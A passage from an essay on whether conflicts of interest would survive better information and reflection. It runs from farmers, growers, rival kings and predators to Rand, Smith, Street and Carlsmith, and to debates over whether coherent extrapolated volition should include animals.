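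This reply works for the canal, since the plans had already fixed the route and building it was always going to harm the second farmer. It also works for the duel if one man is clearly the better shot, because his opponent had a poor chance from the start. The cuckoo case is slightly different, because we may doubt that the host has a volition that knowledge could reveal. Biologists measure the host's loss in offspring, and losing offspring is not necessarily bad for the bird itself. But the chicks that the cuckoo pushed out had an interest in staying in the nest, whatever their parent knew. In all these cases the harm was present, or at least likely, before anyone recognized it.

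### Growers who learn too early

In the next example, both parties' beliefs are accurate. One grower's field is on low ground and another's is on high ground. A wet year will drown the low field, a dry year will parch the high one, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The surviving field will yield 100 sacks of grain and the other nothing. The first few sacks keep a family from hunger and later ones matter less, so let the value of a harvest be the square root of the number of sacks.

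| Arrangement | Grower whose field survives | Grower whose field fails | Value each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his own harvest | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| They share equally | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Before they know the weather, both growers want to sign a contract to share. If a reliable forecast arrives before they sign, the grower whose field will survive has no selfish reason to sign, and the other has nothing to offer him. If they have already signed a binding contract, each still gets 50 sacks.

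Each grower would therefore give as many as 25 sacks to have the forecast delayed until they had signed the contract. The contract gives him 50 sacks, whereas without it he expects a value of 5, the same as he would get from 25 sacks for certain.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) shows this for a market in which people own different claims to future goods. If they dislike risk and cannot use news about the future to produce more, they will prefer that nobody announces it before they trade. Together, they would pay an informed outsider to stay silent. The harm disappears if they can trade before the announcement. If they can use the news to produce more, that gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. The growers might welcome an early forecast if it let them both plant on the ground that would survive.

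Better information can also create a conflict when only one person receives it. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, everyone has the same goods, wants and beliefs. If only one person learns the future, they can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading on that knowledge, but if everyone learns it, the figure stays at 9.54. The trading produces no additional goods, so the informed person gains at the expense of the others. Correcting only one party's beliefs can therefore leave the other worse off.

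The reply that the conflict was already there does not fit the growers well, because both correctly put the chance of a wet year at a half. Hirshleifer distinguishes *discovery*, which is recognizing something hidden that may already exist, from *foreknowledge*, which is learning early what will become evident in time anyway. Reading the plans for the canal is discovery, whereas getting a forecast is foreknowledge. If next year's weather is still undetermined, there is no fact yet about which grower would do better by refusing to share.

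Before the forecast, the growers could have made a contract that both had good reason to want. Afterwards, they can no longer make it by free agreement. The forecast therefore removes an option as well as revealing their interests. This is true even if the present state of the atmosphere already determines the weather, so that one grower's interest always lay in refusing.

An extrapolating system could do the same damage without telling the growers anything. If it predicted what each would want knowing next year's weather, one would want to share and the other would not. The system would then find no agreement on the contract, although both growers want to sign it.

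Yudkowsky's clause that the procedure should count only the desires people want it to count might help, since both growers would tell the system to leave out the weather. But the farmers would also tell it to leave out the canal's route, because each expects to gain from the canal only while his neighbour stays ignorant. The system could use Mongin's test to respect the growers' request and refuse the farmers'. The growers want to avoid the news for the same reason, and would still want to avoid it after sharing everything they know about the chances. The farmers' reasons conflict, and if they agreed on an estimate of the route, they could no longer both expect to gain from leaving it out.

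## Conflicts over bodies and food that full knowledge leaves in place

In the early sixteenth century, King Francis I of France and the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V both claimed the duchy of Milan. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant repeats a joke in which Francis pledges that he wants the same thing his brother Charles wants, which is Milan.

Kant rejected the view that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal law because everyone has it. He argued that each person desires their own happiness, so if everyone acted on this desire, the result would be the opposite of harmony. Their aims might happen to fit together, but nothing guarantees it. He thought self-love could not be a law even if all rational beings agreed completely about what brings pleasure and how to get it.

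Neither king had to be mistaken about anything. If both had studied Milan's taxes and fortresses in detail, they might have wanted it more.

### Wants that refer to the one who has them

Francis wants "that I rule Milan", and Charles could state his own want in the same words. Because "I" refers to a different man in each case, the two outcomes cannot both happen. A want whose content refers to whoever has it is called *agent-relative*. A want such as "that Milan is well governed" describes the same outcome whoever has it.

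| Who has the want | "That I rule Milan" comes true if | "That Milan is well governed" comes true if |
|---|---|---|
| Francis | Francis rules Milan | Milan is well governed |
| Charles | Charles rules Milan | Milan is well governed |

Suppose two copies of Francis had the same character, memories and beliefs. They would respond in the same way to every argument, yet each would still want to rule Milan himself. If they only wanted Milan to be well governed, they would agree about who should rule it, because they would agree about who would do it best. Correcting people's errors makes their beliefs more alike, but this cannot end a conflict between two people whose beliefs are already identical.

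The two kings, Francis and Charles, want opposite things for the same reason, whereas the people in Mongin's bridge example wanted the same thing for opposite reasons. A system that checks volitions for coherence would therefore have to replace "I" with a name before comparing them. Otherwise it would count the kings as unanimous.

Agent-relative wants are often compatible. Two hotel guests may each want "that I have breakfast", and both can have it if the kitchen has enough food. Such wants conflict only when no feasible outcome satisfies both.

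### The lion and the gazelle

Suppose a starving lion has one gazelle within reach and is too weak to hunt again. In the table, 1 means the animal lives and 0 means it dies.

| Outcome | Lion | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| The lion eats the gazelle | 1 | 0 |
| The lion does not eat the gazelle | 0 | 1 |

The herder's reason for shooting the vulture depended on a false belief, but the lion's table contains no beliefs. Knowledge would not change any of its four numbers, though it could affect which row occurs, since a gazelle that knew where the lion lay would run, and a lion that knew the gazelle's route would wait beside it.

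The table is zero-sum only with these two rows. If the lion could live on something else that no animal needed, the table would have a third row with 1 for both, and the conflict would end without any change in what either animal wants.

Eating a different gazelle would not have this effect, although it might look that way to someone who considered only the first two animals.

| Outcome | Lion | First gazelle | Second gazelle |
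|---|---|---|---|
| The lion eats the first gazelle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The lion eats the second gazelle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lion eats neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2. The lion and the first gazelle both do well in the middle row, as Follett and the other reader did when they opened a window in the next room of the library. That room was empty, so opening the window harmed nobody, but in the middle row the second gazelle loses.

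Most hunts have less at stake for the lion. If it misses one gazelle, it can usually try again, so its chance of survival might fall only from 1 to 0.9. In the first table, the row where the lion eats the gazelle would then total 1, and the row where it does not would total 1.9. The outcomes would no longer be zero-sum, but the lion would still do better by eating the gazelle, and the gazelle would still do better by not being eaten. The lion also could not keep accepting this small loss, because it would eventually starve if it spared every animal it met.

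### What share of deaths predation causes

*Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024) says that predation kills 55% of terrestrial vertebrates. The figure comes from *Cause‐specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates* (Hill, DeVault and Belant, 2019), which measured something narrower.

Hill and colleagues gathered 1,114 studies in which researchers had fitted wild mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians with transmitters and tried to find the body of every animal that died. The studies followed 120,657 animals from 305 species. Of these animals, 48,791 died, and the researchers could tell why in 42,755 cases. Predators caused 55% of the deaths with a known cause. Their share of all recorded deaths could be anywhere from about 48% to about 61%, depending on how many of the other 6,036 animals they killed.

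These animals do not fairly represent wild vertebrates. Studies from North America make up 85% of the data, and fewer than 2% of the studies come from Africa. People hunt many of the species. The data include no primates or bats, and large animals are overrepresented because early transmitters were too heavy for small ones. Legal hunting was the second largest cause of death, at 17%, but Hill and colleagues point out that the emphasis on game animals may have exaggerated the share of deaths that humans cause.

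Size and age also make a large difference. Among adult mammals, predators killed a smaller proportion of the larger species, and young mammals were more likely than adults to die this way. Among adult North American mammals in Hill and colleagues' data, humans caused 55% of deaths and natural causes 45%. Wild Animal Initiative's *How wild animals die* describes a similar pattern in an earlier review of adult mammals, from 2011, in which predation was the most common cause of death among small species and humans were the most common cause among larger ones.

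The 55% figure also leaves out fish and all invertebrates. According to Animal Ethics' *Antagonism in nature*, most of the animals that predators eat are invertebrates. It cites estimates that birds eat 400 to 500 million tons of insects a year, and that spiders kill 400 to 800 million tons of animals, mostly insects and other arthropods. Predation is a major cause of death among the land vertebrates biologists have tracked, but the data do not measure its share of deaths among animals in general.

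### Parasites and parasitoids

Parasites usually leave their hosts alive. Animal Ethics gives the example of a tick that feeds on a deer and may weaken it. Suppose the tick will starve without blood, and feeding it lowers the deer's chance of surviving the winter from 0.90 to 0.89. The tick gains much more than the deer loses, so the outcomes are not zero-sum, but the deer is still better off if the tick doesn't feed.

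Other parasites do more harm. Some castrate the host and live on the energy it would have used to reproduce. Others tire it, so that it struggles to find food or escape predators. If a predator then catches the animal, the death will probably be recorded as predation, although the parasite contributed.

A host's behaviour can also hide the conflict. The fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* breeds in grazing animals such as cows and sheep, after living first in a snail and then in an ant. It makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may swallow them both. Someone who took the climb as evidence of what was good for the ant would miss the conflict, as with the bird that feeds a cuckoo.

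A *parasitoid* lives in or on a single host and eventually kills it. Ichneumonid wasps, for example, lay their eggs in living insects such as caterpillars. The larvae eat the caterpillar from the inside, saving its vital organs for last, and it dies shortly before they emerge. The larvae of the fly introduced earlier eat living flesh in a similar way.

The wasp larva has fewer options than the lion. A lion needs meat but can get it from many animals, while a larva that hatches inside a caterpillar must eat that caterpillar or die. Its mother could have chosen another caterpillar, but that would only have moved the harm, as with the two gazelles. Some wasps lay their eggs in the bodies of other parasitic wasps, so a larva that is eating its host may itself have a larva inside it. Even if we could explain this to the animals, it would not give any of them another source of food.

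### Rivals and relatives

Conflicts within a species are closer to the one between Francis and Charles, because the parties often need the same thing. Animals of the same species fight over territory, mates and rank, and Animal Ethics notes that some eat their own siblings or young. Two hungry lions at a small carcass may know the same facts and have the same needs, but they are still in conflict if the carcass can keep only one of them alive.

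Family ties reduce such conflicts but do not remove them. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more copies of an animal's genes. A mother passes on half her genes to each calf, so each counts equally for her. A calf carries all of its own genes but on average shares only half of them with a full sibling, so for the calf, a sibling counts half as much as itself.

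Suppose another week of milk would raise the calf's chance of survival by 0.10, but would wear the mother out so that she raised 0.15 fewer later calves on average. The mother would lose more than she gained, so selection favours mothers that stop nursing. For the calf, the loss of siblings counts only half as much, or 0.075, which is less than the gain of 0.10. Selection therefore favours calves that try to keep nursing.

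If the cost to later calves were 0.25, it would count as 0.125 for the calf, and selection would favour stopping for both mother and calf. If the cost were 0.05, selection would favour another week of milk for both. Their interests conflict only when the cost is between one and two times the benefit. Within that range, selection would favour stopping for the mother and continuing for the calf, even if they agreed on both numbers.

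Trivers's theory is about which behaviour spreads, and an animal's genetic advantage may differ from what is good for the animal. The calf probably benefits from more milk, but the mother may gain nothing for herself from having more young later. His argument is therefore better at explaining why a mother and calf behave as if their interests conflict than at showing that their interests do conflict.

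### Van Valen's zero-sum game for energy

All these animals also depend on a limited supply of food. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that this puts every organism in a community in competition with the others. He started with a forest, where sunlight that one plant absorbs is no longer available to the plants below it. Plants use some of this energy to build carbon compounds, which animals, fungi and microbes break down to live. Each carbon atom can provide its energy in this way only once, so the energy one organism gets is unavailable to the rest.

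Van Valen's Red Queen's Hypothesis holds that if one species becomes better at getting energy, the species it interacts with must together lose the same amount. Lions therefore compete with gazelles even when they are not hunting them, because a gazelle burns energy that might otherwise have reached a lion or the fungi in the soil. No species wins permanently, because new competitors replace the ones that die out.

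Species do cooperate, sometimes in a *mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both. Van Valen treats mutualisms as coalitions within the larger game. Suppose the plants in a valley supply 100 units of energy a year, of which antelopes get 60 and insects 40. If bacteria in the antelopes' guts help them digest tougher leaves, the antelopes and bacteria might get 70 between them. Both partners are better off, but the insects are left with 30.

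A mutualism sometimes increases the total supply. Van Valen accepts that the origin of lichens, partnerships between fungi and algae or bacteria, and the spread of life onto land were real exceptions to his zero-sum rule. He thinks such events only set a new level, after which competition is zero-sum again. If lichens grew on the valley's bare rocks and raised its supply from 100 to 110, its animals would then compete for 110. He also excludes newly formed lakes and islands from the rule, and says that major extinctions and changes in weather and nutrients disturb the balance. He calls the rule a realistic idealization and admits that its limits are hard to survey.

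At the conference where Van Valen presented this argument, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport objected that living things use only a tiny part of the sun's energy and could, in principle, all cooperate to capture more. Van Valen replied that organisms are limited by the light their pigments can absorb and by shortages of water and other resources, and that they would already be capturing more if they could. Chris Plowright, a biologist at the University of Toronto, rejected the zero-sum hypothesis and pointed out that irrigating a desert would greatly increase the energy its plants could use. This is a good objection if the feasible set includes technology. Van Valen's reply explains why plants have not used the extra sunlight on their own, but people might enable them to use it through irrigation.

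Even when the supply of energy is fixed, the total good it does for the animals sharing it can vary. The same 100 units could keep ten antelopes well fed or twenty on the edge of starvation. Van Valen notes that two species may evolve ways of interfering with each other and both end up with less energy than if neither had done so. The energy they lose goes to a third species or is used up by the interference. He measured an organism's success, or fitness, by the energy it controls. The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted much of his argument but objected to calling this fitness, which has a different technical meaning in genetics. Van Valen gives a good reason to expect competition for food almost everywhere, but his argument does not prove that whatever is good for one animal is equally bad for others.

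### The claim that rational interests never conflict

According to the old doctrine of the *harmony of interests*, conflicts of interest are mostly an illusion, because people who pursue their own true interest also serve everyone else's. The British historian E. H. Carr attacked this doctrine in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), a book about international politics between the world wars. He argued that it seemed plausible in the nineteenth century because markets kept expanding, and that it suited the well-off, who could present what was good for them as good for everyone.

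One of Carr's examples is the claim that all nations have a common interest in peace. Some nations want to keep what they have without fighting, and others want to change the existing arrangement without fighting. Both can sincerely say they want peace, as Francis and Charles could have if each assumed that peace would leave him with Milan.

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand took the opposite side. In *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests* (1962), she defends the principle that there are no conflicts of interest among rational people. She had already included it in a speech in her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), quoted in The Objective Standard (2011), but only for men who do not want what they have not earned and "do not view one another with a cannibal's lust".

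Rand's main example is two men who apply for one job. She makes four points about them:

- Wanting the job does not prove that getting it is in a man's interest, because desires can be mistaken or contradict each other.
- Each man should judge his interests over a lifetime. He can get a job only if there are businesses to offer one, and she argues that a business with only one applicant for a job would have to close. Competition is therefore good for both men, even though one of them loses this time.
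- Neither man can reasonably claim an interest in the job without considering what it would take to get it.
- If the employer chooses rationally, the man who gets the job has earned it, and the other has lost nothing that belonged to him.

Rand adds that a rational man may need a job but never one particular job, since people create wealth and jobs by their own efforts. She restricts her claim to rational people in a free society.

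Her point about competition is the most persuasive. Suppose the job is worth 10 to either man, other work is worth 6, and each would get 3 in a country that abolished competition for jobs.

| Outcome | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The firm hires the first applicant | 10 | 6 |
| The firm hires the second applicant | 6 | 10 |
| The country abolishes competition for jobs | 3 | 3 |

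Both men do worst in the last row, so they share an interest in keeping competition, and the loser would be foolish to demand its abolition. But each would still rather be the one the firm hires, so their interests conflict within a system they both have reason to keep, much as the two growers' interests do under their contract.

Rand can deny this conflict only by changing what "interest" means. If a man has an interest only in what he has earned, and only one of two applicants has earned the job, their interests cannot conflict. But this is true by definition and leaves open whether the loser would have been better off with the job. Her last point shows at most that the employer did not wrong him, which is a different question. Ben has an interest in recovering whether or not the medicine belongs to him.

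This narrow meaning also fits badly with her wider theory of value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) explains, she holds that whatever furthers an organism's life is good for it, and that this depends on its objective needs, not its preferences. A better-paid job could further either applicant's life. Rand might answer that human needs include living by reason and one's own effort, so a job one has not earned does not really further one's life. That may be right about a job won by fraud, but it is less convincing when two applicants are equally good and the employer can take only one.

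The best reply on Rand's behalf, which does not depend on this definition, is that scarcity is not fundamental, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand (1905—1982)* attributes to her. Today's resources are fixed, but over time people discover new ones and learn to use the old ones better, as they did in moving from wood to coal, oil, nuclear power and solar panels. If you grow more peas and I grow more corn, we can trade and both be better off, so I have reason to want you to succeed.

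This reply is right that a conflict over resources may disappear when people produce more, which is why two job applicants have less reason to be enemies than two lions at a carcass. But it gives up the claim that rational interests never conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy itself accepts that conflicts exist "within a narrower scope", such as competition for the resources available at present. Ana and Ben's conflict falls within that scope, since they need the medicine before anyone can make more. Rand says that a rational man knows there is no such thing as an only chance, but the single dose is the only chance either of them has.

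### Animals that cannot produce or trade

Rand did not intend her thesis to cover animals, and her defenders tend to contrast them with people. The Atlas Society's *Ayn Rand and Contemporary Business Ethics Part Four* calls zero-sum economics "a problem of production" and describes other animals as hunters and gatherers of a limited supply. On this view, people escape that limit because they can produce what they need.

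Rand's theory of value does cover animals, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that all living things have values, determined by what they need to survive. To survive, the lion needs meat and the gazelle needs to keep its body. By Rand's own standard, eating the gazelle is therefore good for the lion and bad for the gazelle. This conflict does not depend on a foolish desire on either side, so her argument that desires can mislead us about our interests does not resolve it.

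We could try to extend Rand's thesis to a lion and a gazelle by imagining that both were rational. A rational lion could understand that the gazelle's life mattered to the gazelle, but it would still be unable to digest grass. It would also have trouble trading for its food, because a gazelle that sold its body, unlike a farmer who sells corn, would not be alive to receive the payment. Rand advises people not to depend on any one customer or job, since they can find others, but the gazelle cannot find another body.

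Some animals have relationships that resemble trade. The antelopes in the valley give their gut bacteria food and shelter, and the bacteria help them digest leaves. Neither partner has to be rational for both to benefit. Rand's idea of mutual gain can therefore apply outside human societies, but it has limits there. These partnerships work because each partner can provide something without giving up its life. A gazelle could perhaps offer a lion something less than its body, but the lion could not live on it.

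Rand's most useful idea for the lion and the gazelle is therefore that production can increase a supply that would otherwise be fixed. A lion cannot produce meat, and growing more grass would feed more gazelles for lions to kill. Someone else would have to produce the lion's food without taking it from an animal that needs its own body.

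## Whether reflection would change what the parties want

The lion and the gazelle would no longer compete for the gazelle's body if the lion stopped wanting to eat it. Better information would not remove that desire if the lion's beliefs were already true. But two of Yudkowsky's phrases, *were more the people we wished we were* and *had grown up farther together*, allow an extrapolation to change what the parties want as well as what they believe.

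### Fred's wish not to hate

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve if he hated him less, and he already believes that hatred never justifies killing. Fred also hopes to become one of the celestial beings of pure energy in his people's myth some day, and hate nobody. He will eventually learn that the myth is false, but Yudkowsky supposes that his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing anyway.

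Fred wants Steve dead, but he also wants to be rid of the hatred that makes him want it. Because the second want is about the first, taking it into account ends the conflict without requiring Steve to give anything up. Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely edit their own characters, we would see Fred's later regret much as we see his regret about opening the wrong box.

Yudkowsky also thinks that such changes would tend to bring people together. The wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. If most people wish they hated less, extrapolation would remove many of the wants that set them against each other. Yudkowsky guesses that most people do wish this, but admits he is relying on intuition and takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of humanity cares about being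 nice.

The same phrase can also create a conflict. Suppose a soldier has orders to burn a village. He pities the villagers, despises himself for it, and wishes he were harder. If we made him the man he wishes he were, he would burn the village. If we first told him that the villagers had done nothing wrong, he might stop wishing to be hard. The result may depend on whether the extrapolation starts with his beliefs or his character. Yudkowsky would let a procedure try the steps in a different order if the first order produced no agreement among people, but that would not tell us which order was right for the soldier.

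### The lion as a wanton

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that wishes like Fred's are what make someone a person. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a *wanton*, a term he also applies to animals and very young children.

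A hungry lion facing a buffalo may want both to attack and to avoid the horns. It will act on whichever desire is stronger. As far as anyone can tell, the lion does not wish it were braver or less hungry.

| Who | What they want | What they wish they wanted | Does the wish count against the want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | Steve's death | Not to hate anyone | Yes |
| A man content with his hatred | Steve's death | What he wants already | No |
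| The lion | To eat the gazelle | Nothing, as far as we know | No |

The lion's motive also differs from both men's. It hunts because it is hungry, so removing hatred would change nothing. Fred and Steve would still be in conflict without Fred's hatred if there were only enough food for one of them.

We could leave the lion's wants as they are, or imagine a lion that could reflect on them. It is not obvious that reflection would make the lion spare the gazelle, or that sparing it would be good for the lion.

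### How much kinder the parties would have to become

To see how much a change in wants can achieve, suppose Ana and Ben each now care about the other's recovery as well as their own. Let *w* be the weight Ana gives to Ben's chance of recovery, where 0 means she doesn't care about him and 1 means she cares about him as much as herself. The value of an outcome to Ana is her own chance plus *w* times Ben's.

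| Outcome | Value to Ana if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben gets the dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| They split the dose | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

Ana prefers splitting the dose to having all of it if 0.7 + 0.7*w* is more than 1, or when *w* is above about 0.43. If Ben cares about her as much, he also prefers to split it. They then want the same outcome, although each still cares more about their own life than the other's.

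If they can't split the dose, only the top two rows remain. Ana then wants the dose for herself at any weight below 1, and at exactly 1 she doesn't mind who gets it. So how much the parties must care about each other to end a conflict depends on which outcomes are possible. Moderate concern is enough when sharing works well, but when only one party can survive, each must care about the other as much as about itself.

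The lion and the gazelle cannot share the gazelle's body. Suppose the lion will eat 20 gazelles in the rest of its life, and each would otherwise have lived. If the lion understood this and gave each gazelle's life more than a twentieth of the weight it gave its own, it would rather starve. The lion and the gazelles would then agree about what should happen, but the lion would die.

A change in wants can therefore end a conflict between volitions without ending the conflict between interests. Even if Ana loved Ben enough to give him the whole dose, recovering would still have been good for her.

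### Whether fully rational beings would want the same things

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a theory on which it might not matter that the lion starts with a lion's desires. According to Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999), Smith's view in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is that what someone has reason to do depends on what a fully rational agent would want them to do. Smith also claims that all fully rational beings would end up with the same desires.

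Full rationality in Smith's sense includes making one's desires fit together. For example, a woman who wants to comfort each crying child she meets could make sense of these separate wants by wanting children in general not to suffer. She might then care about children she will never meet. A lion that could reflect might likewise start by wanting to keep its cubs from pain and end up wanting the same for young gazelles. But its wants would be just as consistent if it cared only about cubs.

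*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) supports Smith by comparing desires to beliefs that people can justify by reasoning alone, such as those of arithmetic. It argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent sets of desires as among fully coherent sets of such beliefs. The comparison has some force, because people agree about arithmetic without checking it by experiment. However, if two people disagree about a sum, at least one of them is wrong, whereas Francis and Charles can both want to rule Milan without either being wrong about anything. A defender of Smith could reply that one of these desires would not survive full reflection, but that is the claim in dispute.

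Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith adequately justifies neither his claim that there could be no truths about reasons unless rational beings would converge in their desires, nor his claim that we can be fairly confident they would. This criticism leaves us without a good reason to rely on convergence, but it does not prove that rational desires diverge.

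Conflicts could survive even if Smith were right, because he is concerned with what fully rational beings would want done in the same circumstances. They might all agree that a starving lion should hunt, that a gazelle in danger should run, and that parents should put their own children first. Two parents who accept this last point but have only one dose of medicine between them would still be in conflict unless they wanted the same child to get it.

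The philosopher Sharon Street denies that reflection leads everyone to the same place. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that what a being has reason to do follows from the values it starts with, given the facts and the need for consistency. One of her examples is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer. Since none of his values conflict with this aim, no one could show him that he should stop by his own standards. Most cruel people are less consistent and may hold a value that conflicts with their cruelty.

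Street had earlier applied this thought to lions. Male lions sometimes kill cubs that other males have fathered. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she imagines humans who evolved more like lions. The men feel that such killings are called for, and the mothers do not hold the killings against them. If these people reflected on their values, they would start from feelings about infanticide very different from ours.

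Charles Darwin made a similar point in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human, but that its conscience might differ from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

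Darwin described bees with a conscience, but such bees need not have considered every argument. Smith could say they would give up killing their brothers if they reflected long enough, but he would have to explain what would change their minds. In Fred's case, we can point to his belief about hatred. For the bees, we would need to find something similar in their values, or show that the killing is wrong on rational grounds alone.

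### Whether human beings would converge

Human beings start with values much closer to each other's than to those of bees or lions. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith doubts that this is enough to make their values converge on reflection. He calls strong human convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Carlsmith begins with an argument that Yudkowsky and others make about AI. Failed predictions tend to correct a mind's false beliefs, but they don't correct its values, so a machine that reflected on its goals could settle on any of many consistent sets. Carlsmith asks why the argument should not apply to people. Human minds are also untidy collections of impulses, and the values people reach on reflection may depend on how they happen to resolve the tensions among those impulses.

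People whose values lead to the same choices in ordinary life can also want different things once they have the power to pursue those values to the limit. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give a patient a painkiller. But a classical utilitarian who controlled the universe would fill it with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer to leave it empty. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would be happy with a future in which people have perfect experiences inside machines. Yudkowsky thinks losing contact with reality in this way would destroy nearly everything of value.

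These examples concern the whole future, and people who disagree about that may still agree about how to run a hospital. Carlsmith's example of two egoists is closer to an everyday conflict of interest. Bob and Sally each want good things only for themselves. Their selfishness might fade on reflection, or each might eventually have enough and start caring about other things. Carlsmith regards these too as hopes that need evidence. He does not claim to know how far people would diverge, and he thinks many would use great power far better than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

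Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, considers whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and want to pursue it. It gives several reasons why agreement today is weak evidence for this:

- People with different values agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may disagree about what to do with them.
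- People have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government.
- People have done little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

If the walkers' directions differ by 10 degrees, they will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. This assumes that nothing steers them towards the same place, and Smith thinks that reason does. Forethought's comparison therefore shows that people who agree now could diverge later, but not that they will.

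Advanced AI might correct people's factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning. Forethought accepts that this could settle many disagreements, but points out that people could start from different values, choose different AI advisers, or alter their own minds in different ways. Some might not want to act on the advice.

Past moral progress does not settle the matter either. Forethought notes that people who suffered discrimination helped to change others' views by protesting, striking and organizing. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot do any of these things. An extrapolation that included only humans would protect chickens only as far as people came to care about them.

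### Asking a model of the animal

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Moret therefore proposes including animals directly. The extrapolation base of his Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV) consists of all sentient beings, meaning all that can have good or bad experiences. Future beings, including any sentient digital minds, would join it once they existed.

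Moret compares the usual proposal with one that extrapolated only men's values. On reflection, men might come to care about women as much as about themselves, but women would have good reason not to rely on this. He thinks the risk is even greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already treat farmed animals very badly.

Moret's method follows Yudkowsky's. An AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind and use it to work out what the animal would want if it knew more, could think better and had longer to reflect. The animal itself would not be changed. Moret argues that even the simplest sentient animal has desires to extrapolate, since it wants pleasant experiences and wants to avoid unpleasant ones. He accepts that many animals cannot reflect on their values, but points out that humans also cannot work out their own extrapolated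 volitions without help.

That reply is right about ability, but it overlooks the difference between Fred and a wanton. Fred already wishes to be free of hatred, and he needs help to see where that wish would lead. The lion may have no such wish for the extra thinking to develop. Moret himself says we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

One objection to SCEV is that predators might give the AI violent goals. Moret replies that their victims would be in the extrapolation base too. He thinks the wish to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have, so the victims' wishes would count very heavily against anything that made them suffer.

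This reasonably answers Moret's worry that an AI might cause or allow suffering on an astronomical scale. But it implies only that the victims would outweigh the predators. If 20 gazelles want a lion to stop hunting and the lion wants to continue, the gazelles may get their way, but the lion still disagrees. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence requires agreement without strong opposition, and a lion's wish to eat is presumably strong. Whether a system should ever decide such a case by numbers is a question about how to weigh opposed volitions.

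The lion and the gazelles also both wish not to suffer. A lion that stops hunting will suffer from hunger before it dies. Even if the lion's kills were painless, the gazelles would still lose their lives.

Moret suggests how an extrapolated animal's wants might differ from its present ones. Replying online to a reader who feared that ants could dominate the result by their numbers, he says that the models of ants might want people to *uplift* actual ants, that is, to raise them to superhuman intelligence. He also says that SCEV would aim for the outcome that best fits all the volitions. But he concedes that the AI might sometimes be unable to satisfy everyone, and says that the reader's objections made him less inclined to favour implementing SCEV. The paper had already left open whether anyone should implement it, partly because of the risk of accidents and of a backlash from opponents.

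### Why Yudkowsky leaves animals out

Arbital gives three of Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base. People might be mistaken in thinking that mammals matter, and including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. If mammals do matter, extrapolated humans should realize this and protect them anyway.

Another reason is that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. Yudkowsky imagines them outvoting humans and choosing a world in which existing animals become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. He makes a similar point about including every intelligent species in the universe. Many of them might have volitions as alien as that of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

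Yudkowsky's third reason is fairness to people who do not care about animals. People who do care can use their own share of influence to protect animals, which he thinks is fairer than giving their cause extra votes at the outset. Animals also cannot support the project or object to it.

Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify leaving out other people, since the builders of an AI might be wrong to include them and their extrapolated volitions might contain something horrible. The case for treating animals differently therefore depends mainly on the third reason, which is about how humans should share power and gives no evidence about what a lion would want.

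Moret objects to all three. He argues that if there is a real chance an animal can suffer, uncertainty is a reason to include it. He thinks the animals' victims would probably prevent the horrors Yudkowsky imagines. He also points out that CEV includes young children, who cannot support or oppose the project either.

Arbital defends including children on the grounds that ignoring powerless living people seems unfair, that the children will live in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might be angry if it ignored them. Animals alive today will live in that future too, so the second reason also applies to them.

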